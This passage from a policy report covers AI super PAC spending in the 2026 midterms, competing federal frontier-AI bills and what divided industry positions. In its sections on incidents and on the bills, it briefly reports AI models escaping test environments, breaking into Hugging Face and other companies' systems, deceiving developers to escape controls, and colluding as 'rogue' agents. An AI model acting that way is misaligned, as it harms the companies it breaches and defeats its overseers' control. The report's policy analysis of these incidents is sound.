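Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores, and the Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15 million supporting him. Sledge's lower total of $21.3 million probably comes from earlier filings, since an older Citation Needed count put spending on Bores's side at only $13.2 million. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, another Democratic member of the state assembly.

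The result does not show that the attack ads worked, because voters had other reasons to choose between the candidates and more AI money supported Bores than opposed him. Leading the Future also gained little in policy, as Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

The network may still have deterred some legislators from sponsoring AI bills, because they saw a colleague face $8 million of hostile ads. Nobody can count the bills that legislators chose not to write, but the total number of state AI bills rose in 2026.

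### Checking the $72.3 million

Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million as of 6 November, with $44.4 million from groups that favour regulation and $27.9 million from the other side. Gage took the figures from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication about AI policy.

The $27.9 million figure that Gage used is too low. Hashim and Irwin had already put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million three weeks before the election. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which uses federal filings up to 11 November, reports that Think Big and American Mission spent $27.9 million supporting candidates and another $8.2 million opposing Bores. So Gage's figure seems to leave out the spending against Bores, the network's largest single expense. PaidForPolitics omits Building the Future, a late addition to the network, which spent $2.5 million on one Senate race, according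 to Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026). Citation Needed's total, which includes all three committees, is $37.6 million.

| Group | Spending on federal races |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | $37.6 million |
| Public First's two super PACs | $26.4 million |
| Other groups favouring regulation | About $18 million |
| Total | About $82 million |

The third row is the $44.4 million minus the amount for Public First's two super PACs. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together account for part of it. Gage also lists You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen funds, and Dream NYC, whose donors include staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The sum depends on which committees are counted. Transformer's staff choose them by their known ties to the AI industry, according to its *About This Tracker*.

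With the correction, the side favouring regulation still spent more, but its share of the spending falls from 61% to about 54%. Leading the Future outspent Public First's super PACs, so supporters of regulation spent more overall only because of their allies' spending.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger figure, over $180 million. It counts donations from AI companies, executives and investors on both sides to super PACs and nonprofits, rather than those groups' spending on federal races. Some of the money went to lobbying or state politics, and some was unspent. The largest known gifts also total $180 million: $65 million from Meta, $50 million from a16z's founders, $40 million from Anthropic and $25 million from the Brockmans. The Center may have reached its total differently, but the match suggests that the two figures don't really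 conflict.

Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) puts the total raised by June still higher, at $237 million, because it follows 17 committees and uses tax records as well as federal election filings.

### Results in a Democratic wave

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026), and more than 40 House seats, according to Gage.

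Leading the Future had mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. According to Gage, Leading the Future entered three competitive races and lost them all. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where it spent about $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

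PaidForPolitics, however, calculates that 69% of the network's general-election money in decided races went to the winning side. Both accounts can be right because candidates in safe seats win easily. The 69% excludes spending by Building the Future, and adding that group's South Carolina spending would lower the figure to about 50%.

Public First's record suggests that a candidate's party mattered more than AI as an issue. The Democrats its network supported won, including Scott Wiener, who took Nancy Pelosi's old seat. The network supported Republicans for the same reason, but most of them lost. In one Florida district, the Republican it supported lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future.

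Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together between them opposed ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. The total is 11 if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups opposed, is counted twice. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a very bad year for Republicans. The other was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, so a Democratic wave cannot explain his defeat.

Groups with no particular interest in AI had similarly lopsided results. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), of the money spent in decided races, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans spent 3% backing winners, while the one for House Democrats spent 91%. Isolating the effect of AI money would require comparing similar candidates of the same party with and without it, which is difficult because the networks choose candidates partly for their chances of winning.

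### Polls and ballot measures

The polls on AI that received the most attention in 2026 did not ask voters about frontier laws. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two subjects, so voters angry about electricity bills could give the same answer as voters afraid of superintelligence.

Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their local area, mostly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits this anger with helping Democrats in key races. The anger hurt candidates whom Leading the Future supported, but it is weak evidence that voters want safety frameworks or audits.

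A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose faster development. The question was better than those in the polls on SB 1047 because it mentioned a drawback of regulating and a benefit of not doing so. But it combined safety with data security and didn't describe any particular law, so someone who chose the rules might prefer SB 53, a stricter law like SB 1047, or a federal law that replaced both.

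### Inferring motives from money

Money can buy access, as when both sides of the RAISE Act dispute raised funds for Governor Hochul. It also lets groups act. The Center for AI Safety could hardly have helped bring a bill to the California legislature without grants, and there would have been no $8.2 million campaign against Bores without a16z's money. Funding can also reveal a shared interest, such as a16z's interest in rules that leave its startups alone or the Anthropic donors' interest, in Public First's case, in electing candidates who favour AI regulation.

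Showing that money caused a belief is much harder. Donors look for people who already agree with them, so a group funded by someone worried about AI would probably be worried about AI without the grant. Better evidence would be a group that changed its position soon after a gift, or that sided with its donor against its own stated principles.

The same caution applies to donations to politicians. The Leading the Future network exists to resist strict AI rules, but it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. It may have hoped to change his mind, or wanted a friendly relationship with someone likely to win.

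Donors' employers don't reliably indicate their views either. Todor Markov, whom federal records list as working at Meta's AI laboratory, gave $100,000 to Public First's two super PACs. OpenAI's staff forced the company's president to withdraw money from the opposing side.

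## Congress from June to December 2026

Members of Congress were trying to write an AI law while super PACs ran ads about such laws. In June, the leading proposal would have blocked state AI laws for three years. By 4 December, legislators had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier developers, none of which would override a stricter state law. Congress has not passed any of the three.

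### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act in early June. It combined duties for frontier developers with a three-year block on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The duties resembled those in California and New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that, unlike the state laws, the draft counted an event as a safety incident even if no one had been harmed. However, the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, which both states' laws include.

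The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation aimed advertisements at Trahan, and some Democrats also thought the draft too weak. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), from the research group LawAI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption. Bullock wanted Congress to fix the draft rather than abandon it.

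### The FRONTIER Act of July

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Two more members from each party joined them, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong forum post, called this fast for Congress on any subject.

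The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and has three tiers:

1. Every frontier developer publishes a report with each new model and reports safety incidents, normally within 72 hours.
2. A large developer also publishes and follows a safety framework, and pays for a yearly compliance audit. This tier covers companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years.
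3. A very large developer also hires a licensed evaluator to judge whether its safety measures are good enough. This tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

A company has to meet both financial thresholds to enter a higher tier, so one that spent $5 billion on AI but sold nothing would stay in the lowest. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. As under SB 1047, a dangerous model that was cheap to train could therefore fall outside the law.

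Under the bill, losing control of a model counts as an incident even if no one is injured. The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face that month, although SB 53 did not.

A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license the evaluators, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. Each applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its own tests and methods for approval. An evaluator would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

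Under the bill, evaluators would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, with no maximum level of risk. They could accept more danger from a model that might cure diseases than from one that wrote advertisements, and two careful evaluators could easily disagree about the same model.

Evaluators would report at least every six months, and would examine models that a company used only internally as well as those it sold. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to the recommendations, and the evaluator would then have seven days to judge that response. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, though the department could write rules on when a developer must act.

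The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". In an urgent case, the secretary could issue a provisional order without warning, for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. The developer could ask the department for a hearing but could not go to court until the order was final, except to bring constitutional claims. A judge could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to 10 years in prison.

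Open-weight models get no exemption. Publishing a model's weights could even count as a substantial modification that requires a new report.

The bill also creates no new liability for developers whose models cause harm. It protects evaluators from being sued over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without that protection, few firms might accept the work, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But the developer chooses its evaluator, so keeping evaluators strict would depend mainly on the threat of losing their licence.

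The July bill limits preemption to three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reports. Those subjects make up most of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and this time the preemption has no expiry date. States could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on these subjects, but the bill does not explain what makes an obligation new. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favourable review from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes the bill as overriding new state laws. Others expected it to override existing ones too.

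Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors wanted uniform rules to avoid a patchwork. Capitol Releases reproduces endorsements from the Alliance for a Better Future, which called the bill "a serious step forward", and from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argued that competing evaluators could adapt to new technology faster than legislators could rewrite detailed rules.

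### Incidents and employees' warnings

Washington had started to take frontier risks more seriously before the summer. Bullock noticed the change most among Trump administration officials and dates it to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at cyberattacks. Over the following months, legislators had specific failures to respond to.

The break-in at Hugging Face had the most immediate effect. On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, other House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented the bill as a response to the break-in.

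Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office described the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the statement. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, would track the extent to which AI systems were doing AI research on their own.

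In September Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, warned that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require independent monitors inside every AI company.

Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft before the break-in, and politicians often cite recent events in support of bills they already wanted. The incidents probably had more influence on the details of later proposals. OpenAI's models had escaped during testing, so a law that applied only once a company released a model to the public would have applied too late. The FRONTIER Act already covered internal use, and by December some House members wanted the government to test models before companies used them internally.

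### The Senate talks and the September letter

In September, members of the Senate Commerce Committee were negotiating their own framework, and OpenAI was reportedly the developer most supportive of the talks. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive, with President Trump still opposed to regulation. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026), Everett and Gold thought the chance to act before the midterms had almost gone. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

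On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, citing the summer's incidents and accounts from whistleblowers (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked senators to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent evaluations, including of models that companies used only internally, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

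The FRONTIER Act met the demand for evaluations, at least for the largest developers. It did not set binding safety levels for models, and it would have stopped states from going further on the subjects it covered.

AI safety groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed the letter, as did Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group. Unlike most opponents of the 2025 moratorium, these consumer and family groups signed a warning of catastrophe, including "plausibly existential risks to humanity". They may not all worry about such risks as much as the safety groups do, but they cited them as the reason for a law.

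### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Both texts require outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need a licence under the FRONTIER Act but could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft. The draft would also bar the Commerce Department from setting standards for evaluators or deciding what counted as a safe model. Bullock warned that evaluators would "inevitably compete with each other" to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A developer could choose a lenient evaluator, and no regulator could revoke that evaluator's licence.

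The draft also made it harder to stop a dangerous model. The department would have to ask a federal court for an order and make a detailed case separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", objected that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

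One reasonable argument for involving a court is that a commerce secretary with a grudge against a company could use an emergency order to punish it. Hashim noted that the Trump administration had already targeted Anthropic. But the FRONTIER Act also protects against such abuse by requiring written reasons, offering a hearing and court review, and forbidding the president to block a model over imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. It lets the government act in an emergency and defend its decision afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge first.

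Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois but leave state child-safety laws alone. It went further by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than under existing law. He may be right, but the practical effect depends on how often state courts would have been willing to issue one.

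The draft's preemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluation rules, which the draft would probably have overridden. The company had also argued publicly that governments might need legal power to block dangerous deployments.

The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim praised its rules on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

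Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticisms. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive.

In its draft, Anthropic privately asked legislators for weaker federal rules than many of its usual allies had publicly called the minimum a month earlier. A draft is good evidence of what a company wants because the company chooses the words, but this one may also have been an opening offer, written to attract Republican votes.

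### The three proposals in December

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the Targeted News Service. By then, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three bills.

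| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Who sets safety standards | Who can stop a model | New liability for developers | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private evaluators | Evaluators propose methods; Commerce approves them | Commerce, by emergency order | None | Overridden on three subjects |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Self-certified private evaluators | Commerce may not set them | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Unclear | Overridden |
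| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standards | The government | Unclear | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Unclear | The government, which must approve each release | Unclear | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside companies | The government | Commerce | For models' unintended actions against others | Kept |

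The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, in which a developer has to wait for government approval before releasing a model. Under an emergency power, a company may release a model unless the government steps in, so an overworked regulator lets models through. With licensing, a backlog would delay releases instead. That delay could be a serious drawback if a model is harmless, but it would also keep a dangerous model off the market until the regulator had time to check it.

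Both approaches need a capable agency. Writing about a blueprint for federal rules in June, the Institute for Security and Technology warned in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also questioned whether only about five frontier developers justified a new market of private evaluators, since government testing could be faster and more independent. The SAFE AI Act adopts that approach. Its evaluators would work inside companies and test models before internal use or release.

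The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the December proposals that directly addresses the speed of AI development. It would let CAISI require developers to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that the Act could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This power goes further than the employees' statement in July, which had asked the government for international work on pacing.

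The liability rule would cover actions against third parties that a developer did not intend its model to take. A company in Hugging Face's position, with another developer's models inside its systems, is an example of such a third party. The objection to SB 1047 about other people's misuse is weaker here, because this rule concerns what the model itself does.

The SAFE AI Act's weakness is that, apart from emergency orders, which the commerce secretary could issue almost at once, most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028.

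None of the three proposals overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Rep. Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and cited models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Maloy, who represents Utah, welcomed the act's allowance for her state to set its own safeguards.

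The incidents made it harder to argue for replacing state laws with weak federal ones, but the change also has a simpler political explanation. Obernolte, who led the July bill, has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking. Without a Republican drafting partner, Trahan, a Democrat, did not have to offer preemption in exchange for support. Maloy, a Republican, backs the revised version without requiring preemption.

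### Positions on the December proposals

The positions of Google, Meta, Microsoft, a16z and the main trade associations on the three proposals are unclear. Two of the texts were only days old on 4 December, and earlier positions do not reliably show what these groups think of them. Google disagreed with Anthropic over the Massachusetts evaluations, for example, but it might object less to a single federal system than to separate tests in several states. Trade associations that asked for one national standard did not necessarily support a strict one, or one that leaves state laws in force.

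OpenAI's position is also unclear. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called that week for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", but only in general terms. Anthropic's October draft conflicts with the SAFE AI Act on evaluators, standards, blocking powers and state laws, but the company had promised revisions, so the draft is not proof that it would oppose the Act.

The SAFE AI Act meets all the main demands of the September letter, while the revised FRONTIER Act still lacks binding federal standards. The letter's signatories are therefore likely to support the SAFE AI Act, though this match alone does not show that they endorse it.

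The White House opposed regulation in September but has since imposed some demands on frontier developers. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. Trump might still not sign it, because a president who can already pressure developers informally may not want a statute that sets out when and how to do so.

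Any bill that has not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

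## Whether openness, liability or beliefs about risk divided the sides

Many of the same companies, trade associations and campaign groups took part in the disputes over European, state and federal rules. Comparing their positions across measures is one way to test whether openness, liability or beliefs about risk divided the sides, along with some rival explanations.

### Thirteen actors, eight measures

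The table uses the five-step scale: support (S), support if amended (SA), neutral (N), oppose unless amended (OU) and oppose (O). It gives each actor's last known position before a measure passed, or to date if the measure is still pending. A blank means the actor took no position or its position is unclear.

| Actor | AI Act model rules | EU code | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | Massachusetts | FRONTIER Act |
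|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OU | Signed | O | OU | | S | OU | SA |
| Anthropic | | Signed | SA | S | | S | S | |
| Google | OU | Signed | O | | | | O | |
| Meta | | Refused | O | | | | | |
| Microsoft | SA | Signed | N | | | | | |
| Mistral | OU | Signed | | | | | | |
| Elon Musk and xAI | | Signed one chapter | S | | | | | |
| a16z | | | O | | O | | | |
| CCIA | OU | | O | OU | | O | OU | |
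| Chamber of Progress | | | O | O | O | O | | |
| Encode | | | S | S | | | S | SA |
| SEIU California | | | S | S | | | | |
| Geoffrey Hinton | S | | S | | S | | | |

Several entries are judgement calls. Companies that wanted the AI Act to regulate uses instead of models are marked OU because they accepted the rest of the Act. Anthropic's final letter on SB 1047 fell between neutral and support, so its entry is the step between them. Microsoft told KQED that it had taken no position on SB 1047 and would prefer a federal law. The EU code column does not use the scale because signing the code is a way to comply with a law.

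OpenAI's position on SB 53 is the most disputed. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, written before Newsom signed the bill, lists the company among the opponents. A year later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and independent audits in Massachusetts. The two accounts may both be true, since OpenAI could have opposed the bill and later supported the law. The table uses the earlier position because it was the one legislators had to deal with.

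PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Google opposes the Massachusetts proposal, without giving any conditions.

The last column combines reactions to two versions of the same federal bill. OpenAI's entry concerns the June draft. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) called many of the draft's provisions "thoughtful and worthy of support". Encode's entry concerns the July bill. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called that version "a step in the right direction" but said important issues remained, according to *What They're Saying* (Office of Lori Trahan).

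### An agreement score

A simple agreement score for two actors is *A* = *m*/*n*, where *n* is the number of measures on which both took a side and *m* is the number on which they took the same side. S and SA count as one side, and O and OU as the other. The score excludes neutral positions and the EU code.

OpenAI and Anthropic both took a side on four measures: SB 1047, SB 53, SB 315 and the Massachusetts proposal. They agreed only on SB 315, so their agreement score is 25%. SB 1047 is the only measure on which OpenAI and Meta both took a side. Both opposed it, so their score is 100%.

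| Method | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional positions count as sides | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Conditional positions count as neutral | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| First method, plus the EU code | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| First method, with OpenAI supporting SB 53 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| First method, plus the 2025 ban on state AI laws | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

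Counting conditional positions as neutral raises the score for OpenAI and Anthropic from 25% to 100%. In each of their three disagreements, at least one of the companies asked for changes to the bill without endorsing or rejecting it outright. Someone can therefore portray the two companies as opponents or allies by choosing whether to count conditional positions.

The 100% figure for OpenAI and Meta is even weaker evidence because it is based on one bill. Both companies also supported the proposed federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, which Anthropic opposed, but they made different choices about the EU code.

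### Openness

If openness divided the sides, developers that publish their models' weights should oppose frontier laws, and those that keep them private should object less. This was true of two of the five developers that took a side on SB 1047. Meta published its weights and opposed the bill, while Anthropic kept its weights private and leaned towards support. But OpenAI and Google opposed it despite keeping their leading models private, and Musk supported it five months after xAI published the weights of Grok-1.

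The EU code is no better for the explanation, since Mistral signed it and Meta refused.

Openness affected what people asked for. Chun and colleagues name LAION, a German nonprofit that promotes open-source AI, among those who lobbied on the AI Act. People who cared about open models won specific changes to the Act and SB 1047, but they were only part of the opposition.

The argument about open models is also partly about liability, because opponents of SB 1047 said that legal risk would discourage open releases, according to CalMatters (2024). Openness and liability explain Meta's opposition equally well, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

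By 2026 the debate about open models had shifted to how close they were to the frontier. In September, Lehane wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", since most open models compete on cost and control rather than raw capability. But he expected open models to approach the frontier of that time. If they do, laws based on capability or computing power will cover more of them.

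Some campaigners already see open models as part of the danger. In a statement that Lori Trahan's office collected, Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now cited misbehaviour by Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, alongside the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Companies have also become harder to sort into open and closed, because OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025.

### Liability

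SB 1047 was the only measure in the table that would have let a state sue developers for damages on new grounds, and it met more public opposition from large developers than any other American bill. The later state laws are milder on liability, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that none of them gives private citizens a right to sue. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 315, which fits the liability explanation, but the difference could also be due to SB 1047's release ban, which SB 315 lacks.

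But many also opposed bills that created no new liability. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315, and OpenAI and Google object to the Massachusetts evaluations. In Europe, three governments nearly stopped the AI Act over its rules for AI models, which did not require anyone to pay compensation.

Anthropic doesn't fit this explanation well. In 2024 it asked Wiener to make his bill rely more on liability and less on the state's power to act before anyone was hurt. A company that expects few accidents might reasonably prefer this, while one that publishes its weights might prefer the reverse.

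The Illinois bill SB 3444 is a clearer test of whether liability divided the sides, because its main purpose was to shield developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on it until OpenAI disavowed the shield. Liability can therefore divide developers when it is a bill's main subject, but it does not explain the two companies' disagreement in Massachusetts.

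### Beliefs about risk

People who expect a catastrophe should be more willing to accept rules meant to prevent one, and individual researchers fit this pattern fairly well. Hinton, Bengio and Russell warned of catastrophe and supported SB 1047, while Ng and LeCun thought such fears exaggerated and opposed it. Some of these researchers also had employers or investors with an interest in the outcome, but Hinton had left Google in 2023.

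Beliefs about risk predict companies' positions less well. Among the five developers that took a side on SB 1047, they correctly predict only those of Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which is hardly better than guessing. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill even though their AI leaders had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

Surveys suggest that concern about extreme outcomes is common among AI researchers, which may be one reason why beliefs about risk do not separate the sides more clearly. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more. Many people who took no part in these disputes must hold such views, and probably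 some who opposed the bills do too.

The survey has limits as evidence about legislation. Only about 15% of invited researchers responded, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction could still oppose a bill as badly written or unlikely to help.

Most evidence about company employees comes from the 2024 letter in favour of SB 1047 and the July 2026 statement on pacing. Signing was voluntary, so neither text shows what a typical employee believed. But the 2024 letter suggests that people within the same company held different beliefs about risk.

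Dean Ball, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, wrote that some of the actors whom Encode recruited supported SB 1047 even though they dismissed the possibility of catastrophe. The blog's author replied that a later open letter from people in show business was more specifically about existential risk.

Anthropic's leaked federal draft, which was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, is the hardest case to explain by beliefs about risk. Hashim noted that at about that time the company's co-founder Jack Clark said full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people, might arrive the following year. Clark may have thought the draft was the most Congress would pass, but his belief that the danger was near still did not lead his company to ask for the strictest rules.

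Beliefs about risk may better explain changes over time. Lehane wrote that OpenAI was backing some bills it had not endorsed before because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. That is plausible, but OpenAI also had a public-relations reason to change its position, because its models had broken into another company's systems two months earlier.

### Strictness and cost

A simpler explanation is that companies resist the rules that would cost them most. Of the six explanations, it best predicts which *provisions* they attack. The Markup (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about SB 1047's whistleblower protections, even in long letters to legislators. Complying with these protections would have cost the companies little compared with testing, audits and possible damages.

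Large developers now put up little resistance to published safety frameworks, and most already have one. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus on these frameworks is emerging in American state laws and abroad. The dispute has moved to outside checks. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the trade associations CCIA, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice opposed SB 315 because they considered its audits premature. The head of the Chamber of Progress also objected that companies would have to expose sensitive systems, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

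CCIA (2026) and the Software & Information Industry Association made the case against audits most fully in July, in comments on an amendment to the Massachusetts economic development bill. They asked whether qualified auditors existed, what standards the auditors would apply, how the state would keep them consistent and accountable, and whether it needed to license them. They wanted Massachusetts to study these questions before requiring any audits.

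These are fair questions, and Illinois left several open. But few firms will train auditors for a market that does not exist, so a state that waits for auditors before passing a law could wait indefinitely. Illinois passed its law first and delayed the audits until 2028, which MultiState estimates gives people in the field about a year and a half to prepare.

The cost explanation doesn't fit every case. OpenAI resisted California's SB 53 in 2025 but supported Illinois's stricter SB 315 less than a year later. Other states already required most of what SB 315 did, so OpenAI may have weighed what the bill added to its existing duties rather than the total burden.

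Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluations is harder to explain this way, because the company would have to undergo them too. The Chamber of Progress's record doesn't help test the explanation, because the group opposed all four state bills on which its position is known, whether mild or strict.

### State or federal law

Opponents of state bills often say that they would accept similar federal rules. CalChamber asked for "a national approach" in its letter against SB 1047, and Microsoft also preferred federal law. A company gives up nothing by saying this when Congress is unlikely to act. The claim would be more convincing if the company supported a federal bill as strict as the state bill it had opposed.

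OpenAI came close to passing that test in 2026. It opposed the Massachusetts evaluations, but Lehane wrote in July that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and that states should not conduct "highly technical reviews". His main reason was that federal experts have more resources and access to classified information. He welcomed the June federal draft, which included audits by federally licensed organisations. OpenAI's objection therefore seems to depend partly on which government acts.

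The comparison is imperfect. The June draft would also have blocked state AI laws for three years, a large benefit for companies that disliked differing state rules. OpenAI also supported some state action. In September it endorsed a California bill on designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, although Lehane said the company would prefer a federal requirement for such assessments.

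Other companies may stop preferring federal law if the federal bill is strict. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry criticised the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". European companies also opposed the AI Act's model rules, even though these set one standard for 27 countries and so could not create a patchwork.

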